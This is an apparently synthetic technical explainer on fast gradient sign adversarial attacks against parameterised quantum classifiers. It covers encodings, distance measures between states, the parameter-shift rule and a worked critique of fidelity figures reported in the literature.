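# Fast gradient sign attacks on parameterised quantum circuits

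## Quantum classifiers and adversarial examples

A quantum classifier is a quantum circuit that sorts data into classes. Some of its gates are adjustable, which makes it a parameterised quantum circuit. Its designers tune these gates on labelled examples and read the circuit's measurement outcomes as labels, such as "1" or "9" for a handwritten digit. Like a neural network, a quantum classifier can mislabel an input that differs only slightly from one it labels correctly, if someone has chosen the difference carefully.

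The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is among the simplest ways to choose an adversarial perturbation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it for neural networks. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Lu, Duan and Deng, 2020) applied it to simulated quantum classifiers, where a single step reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from about 98% to zero.

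### Qubits, gates and measurement

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Physicists write its state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², so |α|² and |β|² must add up to 1. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (Watrous, 2025) gives the example α = (1+2i)/3 and β = −2/3, for which the probabilities are 5/9 and 4/9.

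Gates change amplitudes by applying a unitary matrix, which keeps the total probability at 1. The rotation gate R_Y(θ) turns |0⟩ into cos(θ/2)|0⟩ + sin(θ/2)|1⟩. An angle of 0 leaves the qubit unchanged, π flips it to |1⟩, and π/2 makes both outcomes equally likely. The signs of the amplitudes can affect the result of later gates even when they don't affect the current measurement probabilities. The states (|0⟩+|1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩−|1⟩)/√2 both give 0 half the time, but a Hadamard gate, another standard one-qubit gate, turns the first into |0⟩ and the second into |1⟩.

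A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so 8 qubits have 256. A multi-qubit state is entangled if it can't be separated into states of the individual qubits. For example, if two qubits start in |00⟩, applying a Hadamard gate to the first and then a CNOT gate, which flips the second qubit when the first is 1, produces the entangled state (|00⟩+|11⟩)/√2. Measuring either qubit gives a random bit, but the two bits always agree.

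Two amplitudes cannot describe the state of just one qubit of that entangled pair, but a density matrix can. This is a table whose diagonal entries are the outcome probabilities and whose off-diagonal entries record superposition. For (|0⟩+|1⟩)/√2, all four entries are 1/2. For one qubit of the entangled pair, the diagonal entries are 1/2 and the others are zero, and no gate applied to that qubit alone can make its outcome predictable. Density matrices also describe qubits disturbed by noise. Classifiers need them because most designs measure only one or a few of the qubits.

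A classifier usually takes an expectation value from a qubit. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the average over many runs tends to ⟨Z⟩ = P(0) − P(1), which is 1/9 for Watrous's example and cos θ for a qubit that R_Y(θ) has rotated from |0⟩. A simulator computes ⟨Z⟩ exactly, but a real device can only estimate it from a finite number of runs, or shots. With 1,024 shots, the standard error can be as large as 1/32, about 0.03.

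Fidelity measures how similar two quantum states are. For pure states, which a list of amplitudes describes fully, it is the squared overlap |⟨φ|ψ⟩|². This is 1 for identical states, 0 for perfectly distinguishable ones, and 1/2 for |0⟩ and (|0⟩+|1⟩)/√2. Lu and colleagues use this definition, while Watrous omits the square and notes that both conventions are common. The difference matters when comparing numbers, since a squared fidelity of 0.90 equals an unsquared fidelity of about 0.95.

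### From data to a label

Ordinary data must be encoded as a quantum state before a quantum classifier can process it. Amplitude encoding stores a normalised vector of d numbers as the d amplitudes of log₂(d) qubits. Lu and colleagues shrank the 28×28 images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to 16×16 pixels, normalised them and loaded the 256 values into 8 qubits. Normalising discards overall brightness, so an image and a copy at half the brightness give the same state.

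Using fewer qubits requires more gates, because the depth of a general circuit for preparing such a state grows in proportion to the number of features. On current hardware, the extra gates can ruin the classifier's accuracy. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) describes a test on an IBM processor with 8×8 images from two classes. Accuracy was 45.8%, no better than guessing, when the states were prepared exactly, and 95% with an approximate preparation built from a compressed description of the state.

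Angle encoding stores each feature as the rotation angle of a gate. Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026), in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, classify network traffic as benign or as a denial-of-service attack. They compress 78 traffic statistics into 4 numbers between 0 and π and encode each number xᵢ by applying R_Y(xᵢ) to qubit i. This takes one gate per feature, and it takes one qubit per feature unless the circuit takes in the data over many layers. Wendlinger and Tscharke (2024), in *Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning*, use 32 layers to feed 256 pixels into an 8-qubit circuit. Each pixel enters three times, which gives 768 rotation angles. Each angle is a pixel value times a trained weight, plus a trained offset.

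In the simpler designs, the trainable layers follow the encoding. A typical layer rotates every qubit by adjustable angles and then entangles the qubits with fixed two-qubit gates. Without the entangling gates, the qubit that Ajmal and colleagues measure would depend on only one of the four traffic features. Their circuit has 3 layers with two angles per qubit, giving 24 parameters. Lu and colleagues use three angles per qubit in each layer, with 10 layers to distinguish the digits 1 and 9 and 40 layers to distinguish 1, 3, 7 and 9.

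A two-class classifier needs only one measured qubit. Ajmal and colleagues read a positive ⟨Z⟩ as benign and a negative one as an attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, convert ⟨Z⟩ into a probability, p = (⟨Z⟩+1)/2, so the label changes at p = 0.5. The decision margin is the distance between the output and this threshold. Inputs with ⟨Z⟩ = 0.9 and ⟨Z⟩ = 0.05 get the same label, but the first has a much wider margin.

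Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single example is −log of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. For the two inputs just mentioned, the losses are 0.05 and 0.64 if the predicted labels are correct. If the classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Ajmal and colleagues instead use a hinge loss, which also falls as ⟨Z⟩ moves towards the correct end of its range.

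An ordinary computer then adjusts the angles step by step to lower the average loss over the training data. This requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each angle, which a simulator gets by automatic differentiation and a quantum device by the parameter-shift rule, which uses the circuit's outputs at two shifted settings of the angle. Lu and colleagues reached 98% test accuracy after about fifteen passes through 11,633 training images of 1s and 9s. When Ajmal and colleagues trained their small circuit from five random starting points, test accuracy was near 92% in some runs and near 75% in the others. A robustness figure from one trained circuit may therefore depend on the random starting point of its training.

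Two readouts are common for classifiers with more than two classes. Lu and colleagues measure several output qubits together. Two qubits have four joint outcomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, one for each of four digits, and the most probable outcome gives the label. For training, they encode the correct label as a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. Wendlinger and Tscharke instead use ⟨Z⟩ on four separate qubits as four class scores, s₁ to s₄, and predict the class with the largest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the cross-entropy by dividing each exp(sₖ) by the sum of all four exponentials.

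This second readout limits the classifier's confidence. Every ⟨Z⟩ lies between −1 and 1, so with four classes and no rescaling of the scores, no softmax probability can exceed about 0.71. In Wendlinger and Tscharke's run, the loss on held-out images was still 1.00 when accuracy had reached 98%. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 for the correct class, compared with 0.25 for guessing, so a classifier can be nearly perfectly accurate while only slightly favouring the right answer.

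### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

Training keeps the data fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker can turn this around, keeping the trained parameters fixed and changing the data to raise the loss. If a small change of this sort makes the classifier err, the changed input is an adversarial example. FGSM computes the change in one step:

x* = x + ε sign(∇L)

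Here x is the original input, L is the loss for its true label, and ∇L is the gradient, the list of derivatives of L with respect to the components of x. The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, as +1 or −1. The perturbation budget ε is measured here in the max norm, or ℓ∞ norm, so it is the most that any one component may change. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and ε is 0.05, the attacker adds (0.05, −0.05, 0.05), which changes each component by the same amount even though the derivatives differ in size.

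A one-qubit classifier can illustrate the attack. It encodes a number x as R_Y(x) and assigns class A when ⟨Z⟩ = cos x is positive. At x = 1.4 the output is 0.17, so the label is A. Increasing x lowers cos x and raises the loss for class A, so the gradient of the loss is positive and the attacker adds ε to x. With ε = 0.2, the input becomes 1.6, the output falls to −0.03, and the label changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues used linear functions to explain why tiny input changes can do so much damage to a large classifier. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs with weights w₁ to wₙ. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or εmn if m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. For an image of 784 pixels, with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel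 contributes 0.01 on average, but together they shift the sum by 7.84. Random noise has no such effect on average, because its contributions vary in sign and tend to cancel.

The same reasoning applies to the loss of a nonlinear model near x. To first order, a change δ raises the loss by the sum of δᵢ times the i-th derivative. The sign step maximises this sum within the budget, giving ε times the sum of the absolute gradient components.

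On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a small neural network to 89.4%. The neural network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of at most 0.007 per pixel, too small for a person to notice, altered the label that a large image-recognition network assigned to a photograph.

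FGSM has held up better than its explanation, which assumes that a network behaves linearly around an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by examining networks along the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart. The line crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, typically more than a line in a random direction did. FGSM still works on such networks, so its success does not depend on strict linearity. It is enough that the signs of the gradient at x are still mostly correct at the end of the step.

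Quantum classifiers are not linear in their inputs either. If an encoding angle enters the circuit once, the output varies with it as a sine wave, which is nearly straight over a short step. In the one-qubit example, the slope at 1.4 predicts an output of −0.027 at 1.6, and the true value is −0.029. The argument also depends on a large number of inputs, which quantum classifiers often lack. An image in amplitude encoding has 256 components whose effects can add up, but the traffic classifier of Ajmal and colleagues has only four inputs. An attack on such a small model needs steep derivatives, a larger ε or a small decision margin.

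The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the sign step several times with a smaller step size. Wendlinger and Tscharke used ten steps of 0.01 to attack their classifier, which tells apart four simple symbols such as plus and minus signs. Accuracy on the training images fell from nearly 100% to around 10%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, though a person could still read the symbols easily.

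### What the attacker knows and wants

The literature classifies attackers by their knowledge, their goal and their timing. A white-box attacker knows the circuit and its trained parameters, and so can compute the gradient directly. *When cheap gradients fail* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) studies this case because it is the strongest, and a less informed attacker needs at least as many resources. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and often attacks a substitute model in the hope that the same perturbation works on the real one. Some attackers fall between the two. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insider at a quantum cloud provider who knows a customer's encoding circuit but not the layers after it.

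An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, and FGSM as written above is untargeted. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the true one. With only two classes, the two types of attack are equivalent because there is only one wrong label.

FGSM is an evasion attack, which changes an input after training has finished, whereas poisoning corrupts the training itself. Ajmal and colleagues tried both on their traffic classifier. For the poisoning test, they relabelled some of the attack traffic as benign before training. The classifier still caught every attack in the test data when 5% or 10% was relabelled, but it missed 38.7% of attacks at 15%. Unlike FGSM, this kind of poisoning requires access to the training data but no gradient.

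### How large the experiments are

Most of the evidence comes from small simulated circuits. Razavi-Far and colleagues compiled a table of attacks in which 25 entries give a number of qubits. Eighteen of these use 10 or fewer, and the largest uses 16. Exact simulation of n qubits has to track 2ⁿ amplitudes, and training repeats the calculation for thousands of inputs and many parameter updates. Lu and colleagues reduced their images to 16×16 pixels to keep the computation manageable.

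Tests on quantum processors use only a fraction of the chip's qubits. Ajmal and colleagues ran their 4-qubit circuit on a 156-qubit IBM machine, with 50 inputs per condition. Li and colleagues used circuits and an IBM machine of the same sizes, with 12 input features and 100 inputs. Zhang and colleagues attacked classifiers on 20 qubits of a 72-qubit processor, in what they describe as the largest adversarial learning experiment so far. The classifiers distinguished the handwritten letters Q and T and sorted 20-qubit quantum states into two classes.

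Li and colleagues point out that at the scale of their simulations, up to 10 qubits, a sensible white-box attacker would copy the circuit onto an ordinary computer and compute the gradient there instead of on the quantum device.

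## Choosing what the attacker changes and how the change is measured

An attacker can use a gradient only if they can change the classifier's input. For a quantum classifier, an image starts as pixel values, is converted to rotation angles or amplitudes, and is then prepared as a quantum state. Different people can access it at each stage, and a small change at one stage can be a large change at the next.

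### Where a perturbation can enter

Raw data are the easiest target because anyone who supplies an image can edit it first, without quantum equipment or access to the machine. Dowling, West and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, treat this as the physically relevant case. Liao, Convy and colleagues (2020), in *Robust in Practice*, say that such an attack is effectively classical, so general results about ordinary classifiers apply to it directly. Processed features are harder to control. To attack Ajmal and colleagues' traffic classifier, for example, an attacker would have to find packets that still work and also compress to the desired four numbers.

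Changing the encoded angles directly requires access to the software that turns data into gates. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on quantum machine learning, Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) note that a cloud provider can see a customer's circuit after it has been translated into the machine's own gates. If each feature sets one angle, an attacker with access to the angles can do little more than one who controls the features. The access adds more in Wendlinger and Tscharke's circuit, where each pixel sets three angles, because an insider could change each angle separately, while someone editing the image changes all three together.

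Lu and colleagues add +ε or −ε to each amplitude and renormalise if necessary. The result is a valid quantum state but often not a valid image, because subtracting ε from a black pixel makes its value negative. No laboratory operation can add a fixed vector to an unknown state, because quantum operations are linear, and adding a vector and then renormalising is not. Anil, Vinod and Narayan (2024) also note in *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* that encoded data normally go straight into the classifier, where an attacker may have no access to them. An amplitude attack is therefore realistic only for someone who can rewrite the state-preparation circuit or produce the same change by editing the image.

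A unitary perturbation is an extra quantum operation between the encoding and the classifier. If one machine both encodes and classifies the data, the attacker has to insert gates into its circuit, and someone with that access could tamper with the classifier itself. The attack is more plausible when the data are quantum from the start. Liao and colleagues consider states that arrive over a quantum network from an untrusted sender or through an interceptor. Gong, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use a similar setting, in which Alice sends a state to Bob for classification and Eve is the adversary.

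Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a general unitary perturbation would be hard to carry out because it may act on all the qubits together and needs very high precision. Their simpler alternative rotates each qubit separately. On 8 qubits, one layer of arbitrary rotations has 24 adjustable angles, while the state has 256 amplitudes. The 2022 preprint of Gong and colleagues' *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings* likewise finds a lower risk from separate rotations than from global operations.

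The broadest option is a quantum channel, which is any physically possible transformation of a density matrix, including noise and loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* (2025) mentions channels as the general case, and the published version of Lu and colleagues' paper also allows them. Some channels are easier to carry out than a precise unitary. For example, a classifier needs many copies of a state to estimate its output, and Liao and colleagues point out that an interceptor could replace some of them. Suppose the original state gives ⟨Z⟩ = 0.2 and the replacement gives −1. The average turns negative once the attacker replaces more than one copy in six. Nowmi and colleagues include interference from another customer's program on a shared chip among the hardware threats. This interference is also a channel, though aiming it precisely would be much harder.

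Studying perturbations of the state is enough to prove robustness, but not to demonstrate an attack on classical data. Lu and colleagues argue that it is enough in general, because every change to the data also changes the state. A classifier that withstands every small change of state therefore also withstands those that come from edited data. But many changes of state correspond to no edit of the data, so a successful attack on the state may be impossible to carry out through the data. For example, Dowling and colleagues show that with one feature per qubit, editing the data can only rotate the qubits separately and cannot entangle them.

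### Distances between inputs and between states

*Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (2020) defines an adversarial example relative to a chosen distance and a threshold. For classical data, the usual distances are the max norm and the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A sign step that changes all d components by ε has Euclidean length ε√d.

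The trace distance T is one of several measures that complement fidelity for quantum states. It is half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the difference between two density matrices, and it runs from 0 to 1. For pure states, T = √(1−F), where F is the fidelity. Some papers omit the half and use the trace norm, which runs from 0 to 2. Dowling and colleagues print the conversion as ½‖ψ−φ‖₁² = 1−F, but the factor should be ¼, because when two states are perfectly distinguishable, their difference has a trace norm of 2 and their fidelity is 0. The error doesn't affect how their results scale with the number of features.

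The probability of any measurement outcome can change by at most the trace distance T. Since ⟨Z⟩ is a difference of two probabilities, it can change by at most 2T. Dowling and colleagues use this bound to guarantee that an input with output ⟨Z⟩ keeps its label if the trace norm of the change is below |⟨Z⟩|. A fidelity of 0.99 still allows ⟨Z⟩ to change by up to 0.2, and a fidelity of 0.90 allows up to 0.63.

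This bound can also be used to check published figures. Lu and colleagues show four digits that their classifier labelled correctly with confidence above 78% before an attack and incorrectly with 73% confidence after it. The probability of the correct label must have fallen by at least 0.51, which is possible only if the fidelity is 0.74 or lower. They report an average fidelity of 0.916, so either that average includes other images or the figures are inconsistent.

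Liao and colleagues relate the trace norm to the Hilbert–Schmidt norm and the Bures distance, which for pure states equal √(2(1−F)) and √(2(1−√F)), respectively. Georgiou, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers*, use Schatten norms, which include the trace and Hilbert–Schmidt norms, to limit how far an attack can change a state. They also require the perturbed matrix to remain a valid quantum state, since not every matrix within that limit is one.

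A budget for a unitary perturbation can instead limit how far the operation is from the identity, the operation that leaves every state unchanged. This is stricter than requiring high fidelity on particular data. For example, the Z gate, which flips the sign of the |1⟩ amplitude, leaves |0⟩ unchanged but turns (|0⟩+|1⟩)/√2 into a state perfectly distinguishable from the original. Anil and colleagues constrain fidelity on the data, whereas earlier work kept the unitary close to the identity.

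### Why one budget does not fix another

A 16×16 image with 64 white pixels of value 1 and 192 black pixels of value 0 has a Euclidean length of 8. Amplitude encoding divides every pixel value by this length, so each white pixel becomes an amplitude of 0.125.

A sign step of 0.03 per pixel has length 0.03 × 16 = 0.48, which is 0.06 of the image's length. A sign step of 0.03 per amplitude also has length 0.48, but the amplitude vector has length 1, so the relative change is eight times as large. It is equivalent to changing each pixel by 0.24, almost a quarter of the range from black to white.

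If the step is uncorrelated with the image, the fidelity after renormalisation is 1/(1+r²), where r is the step's relative length. The fidelity is 0.996 for the step per pixel and 1/(1+0.2304), or about 0.81, for the step per amplitude. A step of 0.05 per amplitude has r = 0.8 and a fidelity of about 0.61.

The encoding matters just as much. Liao and colleagues use one qubit per pixel and encode a pixel value u as cos(πu/2)|0⟩ + sin(πu/2)|1⟩. For a 256-pixel image, the fidelity between the original and perturbed states is the product of 256 single-qubit fidelities. Changing every pixel by 0.03 leaves each single-qubit fidelity at 0.998 but lowers their product to 0.57.

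| Change to the example image | Relative length | Fidelity | Trace distance | Hilbert–Schmidt norm | Bures distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per pixel, amplitude encoding | 0.06 | 0.996 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 per pixel, one qubit per pixel | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 per amplitude | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 per amplitude | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

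Dowling and colleagues derive how the trace norm scales with the number of features, N. When each feature changes by a small ε, the trace norm grows as √N·ε if each qubit encodes one feature. With amplitude encoding, it stays near ε for any N, because the length of a typical image vector also grows as √N. Their ε applies to the data before normalisation, so the amplitude-encoding result doesn't carry over to a step of ε per amplitude.

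Even with two angle encodings, the same change in the features can alter the quantum state by different amounts. If each of 256 features changes by 0.1, the fidelity between the original and perturbed states is 0.53 when each feature is the angle of an R_Y gate, and 0.08 in the convention of Dowling and colleagues, which rotates each qubit by twice the feature.

Whether the attacker changes the classical data or the quantum state can also affect a theoretical conclusion. Georgiou and colleagues studied how much extra data a classifier needs when its training includes attacked inputs. For angle encoding and attacks on the classical data, their bound on the extra data vanishes as the number of features grows. For attacks on the state, their bound depends on the encoding only through the dimension of the state space.

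### The fidelities that Lu and colleagues report

For FGSM on 256 amplitudes, Lu and colleagues report an average fidelity of 0.901 with a step of 0.03 against their two-class classifier, which is higher than the uncorrelated estimate of 0.81. With a step of 0.05 against their four-class classifier, they report 0.528, which is lower than the estimate of 0.61. The calculations below are not in their paper and use only the step size, the number of amplitudes and the definition of fidelity.

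Correlation between the step and the image could explain both gaps. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, the fidelity becomes

F = (1 + rc)² / (1 + 2rc + r²)

A positive c means that the step partly reinforces the image, and renormalisation then largely undoes this reinforcement. Reaching 0.901 with r = 0.48 requires a cosine c of about +0.51, which is high for a sign step. In the 64-pixel example, c can't exceed 0.5 even if the attack brightens every white pixel.

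Reaching 0.528 with r = 0.8 requires a cosine of about −0.22, which is easier to explain. If the software computes the gradient without renormalising the input, scaling up all the amplitudes raises the computed probability of the correct class and lowers the loss. The gradient therefore points partly against the image, and its signs tend to as well.

Zero gradient components could also explain the higher fidelity, 0.901. The sign of zero is zero, so those amplitudes don't change and the step is shorter. An uncorrelated step would give 0.901 if only about 122 of the 256 components were non-zero. Clipping could have a similar effect, because a black pixel can't go any lower if the software forbids negative values. But neither effect can explain 0.528, since an uncorrelated step of 0.05 would need about 358 non-zero components, more than the 256 available.

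A simpler possibility is that the software left out the squaring in Lu and colleagues' definition of fidelity. The unsquared overlap for an uncorrelated step of 0.03 is 0.902, almost exactly what they report. Their targeted attacks on a four-class classifier, also with a step of 0.03, gave reported fidelities between 0.899 and 0.902 for all four target digits. Correlation or zero components would be unlikely to produce nearly the same value each time.

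On this reading, however, 0.528 is impossible for the stated step, because a step of length 0.8 can't bring the unsquared overlap below 0.6. A step of 0.10 would give 0.530, so the stated step size may be wrong. Lu and colleagues also report a BIM fidelity of 0.923 after three steps of 0.1, which doesn't fit either, because changing every amplitude by 0.1 just once is already a step 1.6 times as long as the image vector. Their fidelities are therefore a poor basis for comparing attack strengths across papers.

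A report of an attack could avoid most of this guesswork by stating where the perturbation enters and which distance measure limits it. It should also give the value of ε, whether ε applies before or after normalisation, the resulting fidelity, and whether that fidelity is squared.

### What "imperceptible" means

High fidelity between two encoded states does not show that the images look alike to a person, although Lu and colleagues cite it to support describing their perturbations as imperceptible to human eyes. Amplitude encoding discards overall brightness, so even a visibly dimmed image keeps a fidelity of 1 with the original. Fidelity can also be low when a change is hard to notice. If a vertical line one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, the two images have no lit pixels in common and their fidelity is 0. A claim that a change is imperceptible needs evidence about the images,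 such as a test with human viewers or a limit on the change per pixel.

Quantum data can't be inspected by eye like an image, so the comparable test is whether a measurement can reveal the change. Given one copy that is equally likely to be the original or the perturbed state, the best possible measurement identifies it correctly with probability (1+T)/2, where T is the trace distance between the two states. At a fidelity of 0.901, this probability is about 66% with one copy and about 97% with 20. A classifier that runs 1,024 shots uses far more copies than that, so someone who knows what the original state should be could detect the change easily.

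## Computing the gradient and taking the sign step

To take a sign step, an attacker has to know for each input component whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. If the circuit's outputs are f₁, f₂ and so on, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂L/∂fₖ)(∂fₖ/∂xᵢ)

The attacker gets the first factor by differentiating a known formula. This is especially simple for a two-class classifier that measures one qubit, because cross-entropy and hinge loss both fall whenever ⟨Z⟩ moves towards the correct label. The attacker then only needs the sign of the second factor, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which depends on the circuit. An attacker can compute it in a simulator, measure it on a quantum device or, for amplitude encoding, get it from a matrix formula.

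### Differentiating a simulation

A simulator stores a quantum state as a list of numbers and applies each gate by matrix multiplication. Machine-learning software can record these operations and then work backwards through them with the chain rule. Lu and colleagues used this method, called automatic differentiation, to compute their attacks. Anyone who has trained a classifier in a simulator already has most of the code for an attack. Wendlinger and Tscharke run the same forward and backward pass as in training, but take the gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

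According to Li and colleagues, the method computes a full gradient using no more compute than about five evaluations of the model would take, however many inputs the model has.

The derivative of the gate R_Y(x) is −(i/2)Y R_Y(x), where Y is a Pauli matrix. This operation halves the length of every state, so it isn't a valid gate on a quantum device, but a simulator can still apply it, as *Gradients of parameterized quantum gates using the parameter-shift rule and gate decomposition* (2019) points out. The backward pass also reuses intermediate results, but on a device, measuring a quantum state partway through a circuit disturbs the rest of the computation (Schuld, Bergholm and colleagues, *Evaluating analytic gradients on quantum hardware*, 2018).

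### The parameter-shift rule

On a device, an attacker can only run circuits and average the outcomes. The parameter-shift rule turns two such averages into an exact derivative. The derivation for R_Y(x) starts by writing the gate as cos(x/2)I − i sin(x/2)Y, where I is the identity. Let |φ⟩ be the state just before the gate, and let Q combine all the later gates with the final measurement. The output is

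f(x) = ⟨φ| R_Y(x)† Q R_Y(x) |φ⟩

Multiplying this out gives terms in cos²(x/2), sin²(x/2) and sin(x/2)cos(x/2). The double-angle formulas reduce them to

f(x) = A + B cos x + C sin x

Here A = ½⟨Q + YQY⟩, B = ½⟨Q − YQY⟩ and C = ½⟨i(YQ − QY)⟩, with all three averages taken in the state |φ⟩. None of them depends on x, so the output is a sine wave in x however complicated the rest of the circuit is. Its derivative is −B sin x + C cos x. Shifting x by a quarter turn in each direction gives

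f(x + π/2) = A − B sin x + C cos x

f(x − π/2) = A + B sin x − C cos x

Half the difference between these two lines is the derivative:

∂f/∂x = ½[f(x + π/2) − f(x − π/2)]

The parameter-shift rule computes the exact derivative from the outputs at two points that are far apart, whereas a finite-difference approximation uses two nearby points. The wider spacing helps on a noisy device because it makes the difference between the outputs larger. For a shift of s, that difference is 2 sin(s) times the derivative, so a shift of π/2 gives a difference about ten times as large as a shift of 0.1. Estimating the outputs from a finite number of shots still adds error, which a later section covers.

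An attack applies the parameter-shift rule to the encoding gates instead of the adjustable gates that training updates. Li and colleagues run two shifted circuits per feature, or 24 circuits for their 12 features. If the classifier reads ⟨Z⟩ on several qubits, extra classes don't require more circuits, because the same runs provide all the values.

The correct shift depends on how the encoding defines its angle. For a gate exp(−ixG) with generator G, the two-circuit rule holds whenever G has exactly two distinct eigenvalues. If they differ by Δ, the shift is π/(2Δ) and the factor multiplying the difference is Δ/2. For R_Y(x), Δ is 1. Georgiou and colleagues instead encode features with exp(−ixY), which rotates the qubit by 2x, so Δ is 2, the shift is π/4 and the factor is 1. Using π/2 for this gate would give a derivative of zero for every input, because the two shifted circuits are then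 a full period apart. The attack would leave the data unchanged and so make the classifier appear perfectly robust.

### One qubit, from input to wrong label

The smallest useful example encodes x with R_Y(x), applies one trained gate R_Y(θ) and measures Z. The angles of two rotations about the same axis add, so the output is f = cos(x + θ). With θ = 0.3, x = 1.0 and a true label of +1, the output is cos 1.3 = 0.27, which has the same sign as the label, so the classifier is right.

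The shifted circuits give f(1.0 + π/2) = −0.96 and f(1.0 − π/2) = +0.96. Half the difference is −0.96, which agrees with the exact derivative, −sin 1.3. Increasing x therefore lowers the output and raises the loss, so the attacker adds ε. With ε = 0.3, the input becomes 1.3 and the output becomes cos 1.6 = −0.03, so the label flips. Any ε above 0.27 would have flipped it, since the label changes where x + θ reaches π/2. The encoded states before and after the step have a fidelity of 0.98.

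The attacker should apply the shift rule to the circuit's outputs and then use the chain rule to get the gradient of the loss. Lu and colleagues write the rule for the loss itself and call it exact, but cross-entropy contains a logarithm, so it isn't a sine wave in the angle. In the one-qubit example, the true derivative of the cross-entropy is 0.76, while half the difference between the shifted losses is 1.99.

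The mistake doesn't change the sign step in this example, because the loss always rises as the output falls. The same holds for Lu and colleagues' readout, in which the loss for one image depends only on the probability of the correct class. The mistake can change the sign step for a softmax over several outputs, where the loss depends on all of them at once. Lu and colleagues' attack results aren't affected, since they come from automatic differentiation.

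### Features that enter the circuit more than once

When a circuit encodes the same feature in several gates, Schuld and colleagues apply the product rule. They shift each gate separately, leaving the others unchanged, and add up the results.

Suppose the one-qubit circuit applies R_Y(x) twice, so that f = cos(2x + θ). Shifting each gate separately gives −sin(2x + θ) per gate, and the sum, −2 sin(2x + θ), is the correct derivative. Shifting both gates together by π/2 incorrectly gives zero for every x, as does using a π/2 shift for exp(−ixY).

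In Wendlinger and Tscharke's circuit, the derivative for a pixel is the sum of the derivatives for its three angles, each multiplied by that angle's trained weight. Computing one gradient over all 768 angles would require running 1,536 circuits on a device, but takes a single backward pass in their simulation.

*General parameter-shift rules for quantum gradients* (2021) explains that the basic two-circuit rule covers outputs with a single frequency. A feature that sets m identical rotations can produce frequencies from 1 to m. *Scalable Quantum Algorithms for Noisy Quantum Computers* (2024) states that gates with R equally spaced eigenvalues need 2R circuits. But R should be the number of distinct gaps between eigenvalues, since a gate with two eigenvalues has one gap and needs two circuits.

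Some devices have native gates with more than two eigenvalues. An attacker can break such a gate down into simpler ones and apply the product rule. Schuld and colleagues also describe a method for arbitrary gates, which adds one qubit to the circuit.

### A matrix formula for amplitude encoding

With amplitude encoding, usually no single gate corresponds to a single pixel, but the output is still a simple function of the data. All the gates of the classifier together form one matrix, so each final amplitude is a weighted sum of the input amplitudes. The probability of class c is the sum of |amplitude|² over all the outcomes that the classifier reads as c. If W_c contains the rows of the matrix for those outcomes, then

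P(c) = |W_c x|² = x†M^c x, with M^c = W_c†W_c

Anil and colleagues prove this formula and use it to study universal perturbations. M^c is positive semi-definite, so the probability x†M^c x is never negative.

For an image, x is real. The imaginary part of M^c then cancels out, and the gradient of P(c) is 2 Re(M^c)x. The gradient of the cross-entropy, −log P(c), is therefore −2 Re(M^c)x / P(c). Dividing by a positive number doesn't change any signs, so the untargeted attack is

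x* = x − ε sign(Re(M^c)x)

followed by renormalisation. For 256 pixels, M^c is a 256 × 256 matrix. The attacker computes it once per class, and each new image then takes one matrix–vector multiplication.

In the one-qubit example, the state R_Y(1.0)|0⟩ has amplitudes (0.878, 0.479), and for θ = 0.3 the matrix of the correct class has rows (0.978, −0.148) and (−0.148, 0.022). These give P = 0.634, the same output as before, and Re(M^c)x = (0.787, −0.119). With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first amplitude and raises the second, which gives (0.778, 0.579). After renormalisation P is 0.495, so a step of 0.1 per amplitude flips the label, while the angle had to change by more than 0.27.

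The formula above ignores one effect of renormalisation. If the software treats P(c) as xᵀRe(M^c)x/xᵀx, which includes the renormalisation, the gradient for a unit vector x is

2(Re(M^c)x − P(c)x)

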